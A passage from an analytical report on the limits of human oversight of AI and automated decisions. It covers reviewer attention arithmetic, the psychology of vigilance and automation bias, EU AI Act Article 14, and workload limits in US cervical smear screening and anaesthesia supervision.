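# How many AI decisions can people oversee? Seniority, expertise and attention as limits on human review

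## Decision volume and the limits of human attention

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person can check, correct or stop what a machine has decided. Hospitals, insurers, armies and software companies use it, and many laws now require it. This kind of oversight is older than AI. Senior doctors answer for trainees and law partners for associates, so a few experts vouch for much more work than they could do themselves. With AI, a company can double a model's output by paying for more computing, but doubling the number of radiologists or patent examiners takes years of training.

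A *decision* is any single output with a consequence, such as a scan marked normal, a claim refused, or a command an AI agent runs on a server. *Review* means that a qualified person examines a decision before it takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to undo it. The *decision volume* is the number of decisions a system produces in a given time, and the *attention budget* is the number of minutes of careful review that the available qualified people can give in a day. A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of wrong or dangerous decisions they stop.

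The *supervisory ratio* is the number of workers, cases or machines that one supervisor is responsible for at once. A *delegation chain* is the line of people through whom authority passes, from the person who ultimately answers for an action to the person who takes it. *Accountability* means that a named person or body must explain a decision, has the power to change it, and faces consequences for it. A recorded review does not guarantee accountability. The review was *nominal* if the reviewer lacked the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

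### The arithmetic of an attention budget

A team of five reviewers, each with 360 usable minutes a day after meetings, breaks and paperwork, has 1,800 minutes a day for review. If an AI system produces 10,000 decisions a day, the team has an average of 10.8 seconds for each, which is enough time to spot a blank form but far too little to read a medical file. If a proper review takes six minutes, the team can complete 300 a day, or 3% of the decisions. Reviewing every decision at that depth would take 60,000 minutes a day, the work of 167 people.

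*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the same condition as an inequality, V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the reviewer time each one requires, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, either some outputs go unreviewed or every output gets a less thorough review. The team above has a coverage ratio, C/(V × L), of 0.03.

L has several parts, and a more accurate AI system does not reduce all of them. A reviewer first has to work out whether a statement is a fact, an inference or an opinion, then judge it, then do whatever follows, such as drafting a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that accuracy mainly reduces the effort of judging, and that it does so partly for a bad reason, because people check less when errors are rare.

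Hiring more reviewers gives only limited relief if volume compounds. In Naito's model, with load growing 30% a year and capacity otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Cutting the load permanently by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. Only slowing the growth itself has a longer-lasting effect. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields where anyone may submit work, such as patent examination, court filings and peer review. A hospital with a fixed staff and a caseload it controls may well keep up. As some evidence of growth in the open fields, Naito cites a finding from more than two million preprints that authors who adopted language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%.

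The team that can review 3% of decisions has to choose which 3%. *Tiered review* sorts decisions by risk or difficulty and gives some classes more review, or more senior review, than others. *Sampled review* checks a share, usually drawn at random, to estimate the error rate of the rest, but it stops few errors. If 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, a random 300 will contain about six of them, so even a perfect reviewer will let about 194 through. Tiering could do much better. If the sorting step puts 160 of the 200 wrong decisions into the reviewed 3%, the team has a chance to catch all 160. The result depends heavily on the sorting step, though, because nobody will review the 40 wrong decisions it classified as safe.

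The same limit on attention applies to smaller acts of oversight, such as answering the permission prompts that an AI coding agent sends its user before running a command. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to expect when many AI agents work together.

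### Why queues lengthen before the budget runs out

A team can review at most three hundred decisions a day, and it starts to fall behind well below that number. Decisions come in bunches rather than one every 72 seconds, and some take twenty minutes to review. Reviewers sit idle during a lull, and they can't save that time for the next rush. A busier team has fewer lulls in which to clear the backlog from the last bunch.

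Queueing theory gives the size of the effect. For a single reviewer, with random arrivals and the standard (exponential) assumption about how review times vary, the average time from arrival to finished review is s/(1 − u). Here s is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With six-minute reviews that comes to 12 minutes at half load, an hour at 90% and ten hours at 99%. Five reviewers drawing on one shared queue do better, because a long case holds up only one of them, but the curve has the same shape:

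| Decisions arriving per day | Share of capacity in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 240 | 80% | 3 minutes |
| 270 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 285 | 95% | 21 minutes |
| 297 | 99% | about 2 hours |

These are long-run averages, with any backlog carried into the next day. Going from 240 to 297 decisions a day increases the work by less than a quarter but multiplies the average wait by about 35. Above 300 a day, the wait has no stable average, and at 310 the backlog grows by ten decisions every day.

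When reviewers have more decisions than they can handle, the ones that can wait are delayed. If the decisions cannot wait, reviewers hurry, and the time spent on each falls from six minutes to four, then two. The queue returns to normal, but reviewers catch a smaller share of errors. This decline is harder to see than a backlog because, as Naito points out, an institution learns only of the errors its reviewers detect. When detection worsens, fewer errors appear in the statistics while more of them take effect.

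### How attention fails

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that some minutes of review are better than others, though this report has so far counted them all equally. The failures they found are worst in roughly the conditions that AI oversight creates, where errors are rare among long stretches of correct output and a machine has already proposed the answer.

The oldest finding is that vigilance declines with time. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He built a blank clock face with a pointer that moved one small step each second and, at long, irregular intervals, jumped two steps. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% in each half hour after that. Most of the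 decline came early, so shortening a shift helps only if the new shift is very brief.

It is unclear how far this applies to reviewers. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signal in vigilance experiments appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist or baggage screener studies an image that stays visible until they move on. Mackworth's curve therefore fits someone watching a live feed of a machine's actions better than someone reading files at their own pace.

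The *low-prevalence effect* is more relevant to the file reader. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the classic 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People do worse still with even rarer items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

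Some laboratory misses are slips of the finger, which people correct if the experiment lets them. Slips cannot explain all the misses, because trained experts working with real material also miss more targets when targets are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe gave specialist readers the same mammograms in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% of the cancers when cancers were as rare as in ordinary clinical work, and 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common.

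The reviewer's catch rate should therefore fall as an AI system improves and its errors become rarer. Total harm can still go down. With Wolfe's figures, a system that errs in half of 10,000 decisions leaves 350 errors after full review, and one that errs in 1% leaves 30. But the reviewer contributes less and less to that result, and an organisation that tested its reviewers on a batch full of errors will have overestimated their catch rate.

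Most attempts to remove the effect have failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several, including showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at, splitting the image in two, and forcing a delay before the answer. Adding a second reader has had mixed results. In their own experiment, planting known targets worked. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. In one condition, they scattered 50 extra trials, which always contained a target and gave feedback, among 250 ordinary ones. Students then found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, with no rise in false alarms. Airports do something similar when they project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

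One trial in six was planted, so a team that copied this ratio and did 300 reviews a day would check only 250 real decisions. The method also helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones, so probes would mainly help reviewers catch the kinds of errors their employer already knows about.

A newer study suggests that boredom explains much of why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, ran 1,420 searches with each participant and, after one in four searches, asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. Across the 60 participants in the final data, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect in the majority of the analyses. The study relied on people's own reports, and participants searched for letters on a home computer screen, where even the rarest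 targets appeared in 10% of trials. If the result holds for professional work, extra time per decision will help less than the arithmetic implies, since a bored reviewer can spend that time thinking about something else.

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, adds to both. A person may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. In the classic experiments, professional pilots used flight simulators with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The World Economic Forum essay *The oversight paradox* gives error rates of around 55% in scenarios where the pilot could check the information needed to catch the failure.

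We can't tell from that number alone how much the aid contributed, since pilots without one make mistakes too. A second essay, the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, provides a comparison by citing a review which found that wrong machine advice raised incorrect human decisions by about a quarter. According to the essay, experts are as susceptible as novices. If so, a more senior reviewer knows more but is no less likely to be misled by the machine's suggestion.

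The best evidence on the other side comes from the same essay, which cites research on radiologists who reviewed over 32,000 scans alongside an AI tool. They overrode the tool on about one scan in fifty, and almost nine in ten of those overrides were correct. Hundreds of blood clots would otherwise have gone unnoticed, so review by qualified people can be very useful. However, the override figures don't include how often the radiologists agreed with the tool when it was wrong, so they can't be used to calculate the share of the tool's errors that the radiologists caught.

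### Knowledge hierarchies

Organisations were short of expert time long before AI. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) models how they cope. A hierarchy is a natural solution when learning to solve problems and finding someone who already knows the answer both take a lot of time and effort. Production workers learn to solve the common, easy problems and pass the rest to specialists, who may pass the hardest cases further up.

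The number of juniors a specialist can supervise depends on how many cases they refer and how long each referral takes. If a junior handles 60 cases a day and refers 10% of them, and each referral takes six minutes of the specialist's time, the junior uses 36 minutes of the specialist's day. A specialist with 360 minutes available can therefore support ten juniors. If training reduces the referral rate to 5%, the same specialist can support twenty without working any faster. Specialist time limits how far the organisation can grow, but better juniors and quicker consultations raise that limit. By the same calculation, at most 3% of the 10,000 decisions can again be referred to the five reviewers.

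Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* surveys the later work, which applies the model to wages, firm growth and offshoring. They say the empirical research is at an early stage and has so far confirmed many of the model's main implications.

Oversight depends heavily on Garicano's assumption that workers recognise when a problem is outside their knowledge and ask for help. Suppose instead that 300 of the 10,000 cases are beyond the juniors and they recognise only 240. The other 60 go out with a confident wrong answer, and no specialist sees them. Each case they miss also reduces the specialists' workload, in this example by a fifth in total, which counts as an improvement by the usual management measures.

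Human juniors often show when they are unsure, by hesitating or by asking a colleague. Naito notes that generative models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate. A machine can fill the junior's place in Garicano's hierarchy only if some signal, from the machine itself or from a separate check, shows which cases the machine can handle.

The quality of human review can also decline slowly while headcount stays the same, an effect outside the model described here. Specialists usually learned as juniors by solving the common problems that an organisation would now hand to a machine. The World Economic Forum essay on the oversight paradox gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and never drafts one. Such a lawyer may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

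### Article 14 and its critics

The best-known legal demand for human review of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although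 Union or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The obligations for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't.

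Apart from those two people, Article 14 sets no numerical requirements, such as a minimum time per decision, a maximum supervisory ratio or a required catch rate. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", which leaves the numbers to providers and deployers. An employer could give an overseer a stop button and training on automation bias but only 10.8 seconds per decision. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.

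Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, objects to rules of this kind on more basic grounds. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and found that they rarely cite evidence that oversight works. He reads most of the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform the functions these policies assign to them. His more serious objection is that if oversight does not work, requiring it does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can then point to the human reviewer to justify a tool it could not otherwise have defended.

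The radiologists who were right in nearly nine out of ten overrides suggest that the first step does not always hold. Green's remedy allows for such cases. Agencies would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. They could not use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. This would move the burden of proof from the individual overseer to the institution.

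Green also warns that agencies and vendors can push blame down onto the people who operate the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), names this position after the part of a car that buckles in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

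Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident. Less than two weeks afterward, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

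Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she argues that they had less control than people imagined. In a delegation chain, someone in that position faces the consequences of a decision, which is only part of accountability, without real power to change it. The reviewer with 10.8 seconds per decision is in a similar position. Each approval carries the reviewer's name, and for any single error an investigator can show that the file was open on the screen and the reject button was working.

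## Cervical smear screening: a legal daily limit on slides per person

Article 14 sets no minimum time per decision, but the United States has had one for cervical smears since 1992. Under federal rules, nobody may examine more than 100 smears in 24 hours, and anyone who examines 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes a slide.

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix, which a laboratory puts on a glass slide. A *screener* (cytotechnologist) searches the slide under a microscope for the few cells that point to cancer or its precursors. If the screener finds any, a pathologist, who is a doctor, examines the slide too. If not, the screener can report the test as negative, usually without a doctor seeing it. This is tiered review in which the less senior person does the sorting. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance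 in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, put the national volume at more than 55 million smears a year.

The limit began with a November 1987 Wall Street Journal report on laboratories that had missed women's cancers, under a headline about "cut-rate Pap mills". *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012) notes that people at some of these laboratories read about 200 slides a day or more, entirely by hand. Some employers paid by the slide. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments in 1988, and regulations in 1992 set the maximum at 100 slides a day.

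Little evidence supported the number. Birdsong, a pathologist speaking for the professional societies, told a federal advisory committee that there was no robust data, but that laboratories clearly needed a limit. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, attributes the figure to expert consensus.

### Individual limits

On paper, 100 slides a day is only the maximum. A laboratory's technical supervisor, the pathologist in charge, must set a limit for each screener based on that person's own performance and reassess it every six months. ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), from the screeners' professional society, quotes the rule that the maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". The maximum also falls with the hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may read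 at most 50 slides. Taken literally, the rule requires an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide, even from a pathologist who reads only one smear a year.

Individual limits vary little in practice. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), Robert Bredt, a regional commissioner for the College of American Pathologists' laboratory inspections, estimated that supervisors had set between 95% and 99% of screeners at the maximum. He said he had never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners exceeding the limit. Laboratories checked that nobody had read more than 100 slides, but not how many hours each person had spent on them, and Bredt found the breaches himself with a calculator. After a breach, the laboratory has to re-screen everything that person read that day before it can pass inspection.

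### Machines that choose where to look

By the late 1990s laboratories were switching to liquid-based slides, on which the cells lie in a clean circle covering less than half the glass. Companies were also developing machines to search the slides. In 1999 a federal working group concluded that no single workload limit could suit all of these technologies, according to *Image-Assisted Cytology Workload Assessment and Measure* (2013), a planning document from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2003 the government required manufacturers to set a maximum workload for their products and state it on the label.

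The FDA approved the first such machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, that year. Its computer scans the slide and picks 22 fields of view, and a motorised microscope shows the screener each one. The screener may report the slide as negative if all 22 look normal, but must examine the whole slide if anything looks wrong. A rival machine, FocalPoint GS, followed in 2008 with 10 fields. Their labels allowed up to 200 slides a day for ThinPrep and 170 for FocalPoint.

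No one in the trials had sustained those rates for a full day. Faison (2012) explains in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* that the FDA calculated how many slides each screener read per hour, took a rate near the top of the range (the 85th to 90th percentile) and multiplied it by eight, without allowing for breaks. It excluded data from any screener whose accuracy fell. The limit is therefore an estimate, extrapolated from short days, of what a fast screener who stays accurate might do. Elsheikh points out that the highest ThinPrep average, 230 slides a day, came from someone who screened for 4.2 hours a day, and that no FocalPoint screener averaged more than five hours. Faison defends extrapolation as acceptable for setting an upper limit, but not for setting an everyday workload.

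Another problem with the labels was that each slide counted as one, whether the screener checked only 22 fields or went on to search the whole slide. In Faison's example, half of a laboratory's 200 slides need a full search, so its screener would do 100 full searches, already the legal maximum for a day, plus 100 field checks. In 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count a field-of-view check as 0.5 of a slide, a full review as 1 and a slide that needs both as 1.5, with a daily total of no more than 100.

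If *p* is the share of slides that need both, the average slide counts as 0.5(1 − *p*) + 1.5*p*, or 0.5 + *p*, so a screener may read at most 100/(0.5 + *p*) slides a day. If 20% of slides need both, the average is 0.7 and the limit is 142 slides.

| Slides needing both reviews | Average count per slide | Most slides in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 166 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 142 |
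| 30% | 0.8 | 125 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 100 |

The FDA chose these weights partly because laboratories could use them easily. In the ThinPrep trial, 22% of slides had both a field check and a full review. At 200 slides in 480 minutes, the average slide gets 2.4 minutes. If a full review takes 4.8 minutes, a field check must take about 1.35 minutes, which counts as 0.28 of a slide. With the unrounded weights (0.28 and 1.28), the laboratory in the example could review up to 208 slides, instead of the 142 allowed when 0.28 is rounded up to 0.5.

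Screeners spend only part of the 2.4 minutes looking at cells. Elsheikh estimates that handling the slide takes 48 seconds and the computer entries take 43 seconds. At 200 slides a day, that leaves 53 seconds for 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds for each.

The count also penalises caution. A screener who decides that an odd-looking cell is harmless uses half a slide of the day's allowance, while one who decides to check uses one and a half. Bredt told Paxton that some people in the field object to penalising screeners for finding abnormalities. The higher count is a fair measure of time, since a full search takes longer. But it means that skipping full searches benefits screeners under pressure to get through more slides and employers who want more slides screened.

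### What screeners do when they speed up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested this directly. They took three ThinPrep screeners in an Indianapolis laboratory off all other duties for eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three more, and then tried to go about 15% faster still for the last two. They read 9,667 smears in total, and colleagues outside the study re-read every one.

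Between the first phase and the last, the average workload rose from 87.8 to 118.5 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The screeners sent a smaller share of slides for a full search (20.1%, down from 25.2%) and reported a smaller share as abnormal (8.3%, down from 10.4%). Based on the re-reading, the share of abnormal slides they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

In interviews afterwards, they said they had reached these speeds by no longer glancing outside the 22 fields and by ignoring subtle signs that would normally have led them to search the whole slide. Two of them used a timer. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three thought they could not work this fast routinely.

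The statistics are weaker evidence than the interviews. Missed slides rose from 11 in the first phase to 21 in the last, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. The researchers argued that re-readers find only about 30% of misses, so they tripled both counts and got a highly significant result. The original 8% figure is more reliable because tripling the counts adds no new observations.

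The 8.3% also doesn't match the paper's own counts for the last phase. The combined results list 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, or 9.7%, while the three screeners' separate counts add up to 267, or 8.6%. The fall from 10.4% is larger than chance would easily explain if the count is 267, but not if it is 300.

Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three FocalPoint screeners at another laboratory, and their figures, reported by Elsheikh, make the result more believable. As the load rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, the share of slides given a full search fell from 38% to 19%, and the share reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Both studies are small and short, and the Indianapolis screeners knew that colleagues would re-read all their slides, which may have made them less careful. Still, screeners in both laboratories saved time by choosing to do a full search less often.

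Almost all of this was legal. By the FDA's 2010 count, the Indianapolis screeners went from an average of 66 slides a day at their usual speed to 83 in the last phase. The legal limit for the 6.7 hours they spent screening was about 84. The FocalPoint screeners went from about 67 to 79.

### Seventy a day

In 2011, an American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh proposed a lower limit. It recommended that a laboratory's average workload not exceed 70 slides a day on the FDA's count, which is 100 actual slides if 20% need both reviews. It also said screeners should spend no more than seven hours a day on smears, with compulsory breaks, and should fully search at least 15% of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results if that is higher. The minimum for full searches addresses the shortcut that both studies found, which a daily limit alone does not.

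A limit of 70 slides a day fits the evidence fairly well because it is just above both groups' normal pace. But neither study showed where between roughly 67 and 80 slides accuracy starts to fall. Several professional societies endorsed the proposal. The College of American Pathologists agreed that the existing limits might be too high for the average screener but wanted more research first.

The CDC responded with a timing study. It planned to survey all 1,245 US cytology laboratories and then time a sample of screeners at work. Gutierrez presented results from 102 of the screeners in 2016. The median time for a full review was close to the 4.8 minutes that the law implies. The FDA also looked at the 75th percentile, the time within which screeners finish three-quarters of slides, and this was further from 4.8 minutes. A limit that gave slower people and harder slides enough time might have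 to be below 100 slides a day.

Field checks may need more time than the FDA's count assumes. *Time consumed by microscopic and nonmicroscopic tasks in image-assisted gynecologic screening* (2016) timed 11 screeners on 550 slides, then timed 10 screeners who each read the same 20 slides. In the second part, nearly every slide that needed only a field check took longer than the allotted 2.4 minutes. Screeners spent about 60% of the time for these slides on tasks away from the microscope. They finished most slides that needed both a field check and a full review within the allotted 7.2 minutes.

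### One number or many

Gutierrez proposed giving each screener personal weights. The imaging system would start everyone at the median times, then update each person's times using their previous two to four weeks of work. This would suit naturally quick or slow screeners, but it measures speed, not accuracy. A screener who rushed for a month would get lower weights and so be allowed to read more slides. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a fixed range, which would limit this problem but not remove it. The FDA's standard count was still on a product label in 2024.

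There is still a strong case for individual limits, because both screeners and patients differ. In the Indianapolis study, the slowest screener went from 79 slides a day to 110 and reported 6% fewer of them as abnormal, in relative terms. The fastest went from 98 to 128 and reported 27% fewer. Andrew Renshaw and Elsheikh found that a screener's catch rate depends more on the number of abnormal slides than on the total number. By their estimate, the catch rate with ThinPrep starts to fall at about seven abnormal slides a day, which means 70 slides where 10% are abnormal but only about 47 where 15% are. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, Gill (2012) wanted lower limits but asked the government not to make them absolute, because future machines might allow people to screen more slides.

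Neither speed-up study supports the argument, made by some laboratory directors, that certain screeners work better above 100 slides a day because they get into a rhythm. More importantly, supervisors can already set individual limits, and by Bredt's estimate they set almost everyone's at the legal maximum. Any legal maximum is therefore likely to become the limit for nearly everyone, which is a good reason to set it low and make people earn exceptions.

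New York has had a system of that kind. It allows 80 gynaecological slides a day, and a laboratory director can raise that to as many as 96 for a screener who has a good record and reads nothing else. *Specialty Requirements by Category* (New York State Department of Health, 2026), published in August, proposes to raise the general limit to 100 and delete the exception. Supervisors would still have to assess each screener every six months. The change is larger than it looks, because New York counts only the hours a person spends examining slides. Someone who screens for seven hours may now read 70 slides, the number the task force proposed as an average, and could read 87 under the proposal.

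### Checking one negative slide in ten

A limit on slides gives screeners time but doesn't show whether they use it well. The main check on this under US rules is that a pathologist, a supervisor or an experienced screener must re-examine at least 10% of the slides that screeners have called negative.

This re-reading does little for the individual patient. If the laboratory picks the slides at random, a missed abnormality has a one-in-ten chance of a second look, and the second reader may miss it too. With the 30% success rate that Elsheikh and colleagues used for re-reading, the chance of a correction is 3%.

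Given enough time, the re-check works better as a measure of the screener. If the Indianapolis laboratory had re-read only a tenth of the slides, it would have found about one miss in the three weeks at normal speed and two in the last fortnight, too few for a supervisor to learn anything from. Over six months at the same rates, the re-check would find about three misses for a screener working at normal speed and nine for one working at the fastest speed. A supervisor could notice that difference, so six months is about the right interval for reassessment.

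But the result depends on the second reader as much as on the first. In Gill's example, a screener catches 90 of 100 abnormal slides, and re-reading all the rest finds half of the other ten. The laboratory then knows of 95 abnormal slides and estimates that the screener missed about 5% of them. If the screener instead catches only 70, and a poor re-reader finds an eighth of the other 30, the laboratory knows of about 74 and again estimates that the screener missed about 5%. Gill cites a laboratory that re-screened 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. He suspects the re-screening in such cases, and notes that laboratories have little incentive to do it well.

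The low-prevalence effect is also severe for re-readers, because the first screener has already removed most of the abnormal slides. Planting known abnormal slides among the negatives, as Becker and colleagues did with letters in their experiment, would help with both problems. The laboratory would know how many planted slides there were to find, so when a re-reader found few errors, it could tell whether the screener had made few or the re-reader had missed them.

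When a woman has a new high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory must also re-read all her negative slides from the previous five years. These slides are much more likely to contain misses than a random tenth of negative slides, but the re-reading comes too late to prevent her lesion.

Screeners and pathologists must also take periodic proficiency tests. For the tests to be fair, they have to use slides on which experts agree. The College of American Pathologists' programme uses slides that readers at many laboratories have already examined, with 90% giving the same diagnosis. The pathologist Ann Moriarty, who chaired the college's cytopathology committee, told Paxton that this selects the clearest slides, so the tests don't identify people who do poorly in their daily work. She thought that the tests had no effect on quality, and that workload limits were among the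 main reasons it had improved since 1988.

### Whole-slide AI

The newest machines replace the microscope with a screen. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the label for one of them, describes software that photographs the whole slide and shows the screener a gallery of the cells it selects as most relevant. The screener must look at the entire gallery and can also move around the full image. If doubt remains, someone examines the glass slide. Each case counts as half a slide, so a person may review up to 200 cases a day, but a case that also needs a full review on glass counts as 1.5 slides.

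This removes part of the old penalty for caution, because a screener who searches the rest of the digital image uses no more of the allowance than one who stops at the gallery. But the extra work no longer counts toward the limit, so a screener can legally review 200 cases a day however difficult they are.

FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* describes the system's main trial. Three teams at each of four laboratories, each with one screener and one pathologist, read 1,994 slides by hand and again with the AI. They caught 81.5% of high-grade lesions and cancers with the AI, up from 74.0% without it, but also raised more false alarms.

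The trial also timed the 12 screeners. Their median times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, and the fast ones were about as accurate as the slow ones. This doesn't support Hologic's conclusion that review time had no effect on performance, because the comparison is between different people at paces they chose themselves, and the fast ones may be more skilled. Elsheikh and colleagues asked the same people to speed up, which is closer to what happens when an employer wants more slides. Between 31% and 39% of the trial slides were abnormal, several times the usual rate, and the screeners were not working on the trial full-time, so the trial can't show how many abnormal slides someone would catch in a routine day of 200 cases.

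Genius does seem to save time, though. Kathleen Murphy and colleagues measured 70.1 seconds a case with Genius and 138.0 with the older ThinPrep system, and agreement with the final diagnosis was similar. At that speed 200 cases take less than four hours, so the eight-hour minimum now limits screeners more than the time they need to review the cases. Hologic's product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, advertises the half-slide count as a way to increase a laboratory's "workload potential".

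## Anaesthesia: one specialist supervising up to four operations

A laboratory short of screeners can finish a batch of cervical smears the next day, but a patient who stops breathing under anaesthesia needs help within minutes. A doctor supervising several operations at once can have enough time in total for all of them and still be in another room when a patient needs help.

Anaesthesiologists are doctors who keep patients unconscious or numb, and stable, during surgery. Their work is most demanding at *induction*, when the patient loses consciousness, and at *emergence*, when the patient wakes. The University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* describes the most common American arrangement, in which one anaesthesiologist directs several other clinicians, each of whom stays with one patient throughout the operation. Some of these clinicians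 are residents, doctors still training in the specialty. Others are nurse anaesthetists, who usually have a nursing degree, experience in acute care and a master's degree in anaesthesia.

### The medical direction rule

Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, pays an anaesthesiologist for the "medical direction" of up to four operations at once. *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), lists seven conditions for each patient. Before surgery, the anaesthesiologist must examine the patient and prescribe the anaesthetic plan. During surgery, they must take part in person in the most demanding stages, including induction and emergence, check on the patient at frequent intervals, and remain physically present and available for emergencies. They must also ensure that a qualified person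 does whatever they don't do themselves, and provide any care needed afterwards.

The nurse anaesthetist or resident can do the rest, which takes up most of the time. They watch the monitors and adjust the drugs through the long middle of the operation, and they can do much of the induction with the anaesthesiologist beside them. This is tiered review applied to the stages of a case. Everyone knows in advance when induction will come, so deciding which stages need the specialist is easier than picking out an abnormal slide, although staff can't predict emergencies this way.

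The regulation's only stated reason for stopping at four is that the anaesthesiologist must be able to meet all seven conditions, and it includes no calculation. Other limits are lower. An anaesthesiologist who is teaching residents may cover only two cases at once, according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from Noridian, a company that handles Medicare claims. *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan* reports that the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists wants one doctor for each nurse, with no doctor supervising several rooms.

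The limit of four operations is also less strict than the limit of 100 smears a day. An anaesthesiologist may take on a fifth operation, but Medicare then classes the work as "medical supervision" rather than "medical direction". The anaesthesiologists Abouleish and Stead point out that medical supervision has much lighter requirements, and that only medical direction obliges the doctor to take part in the most demanding stages.

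### How often two patients need the same doctor

Suppose each two-hour operation needs the anaesthesiologist in person for 12 minutes, or 10% of the time. Four rooms then take up 40% of the anaesthesiologist's day, which looks like a light load. If those minutes fall at random, the chance that at least two of *n* rooms need the doctor at any given moment is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

where *p* is 0.1. The two subtracted terms are the chance that no room needs the doctor and the chance that exactly one does. The result is 1% for two rooms and 5.2% for four. The workload has doubled, but the overlap has grown fivefold, because any pair of rooms can clash and four rooms make six pairs.

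But hospitals like to begin the day's first operations at about the same time. Suppose an anaesthesiologist supervises n operations, and each patient is ready at a random moment between 7 and 8 in the morning and then needs 20 minutes with the anaesthesiologist. Since 20 minutes is a third of the hour, the chance that at least two of these visits overlap is 1 − (1 − (n − 1)/3)ⁿ.

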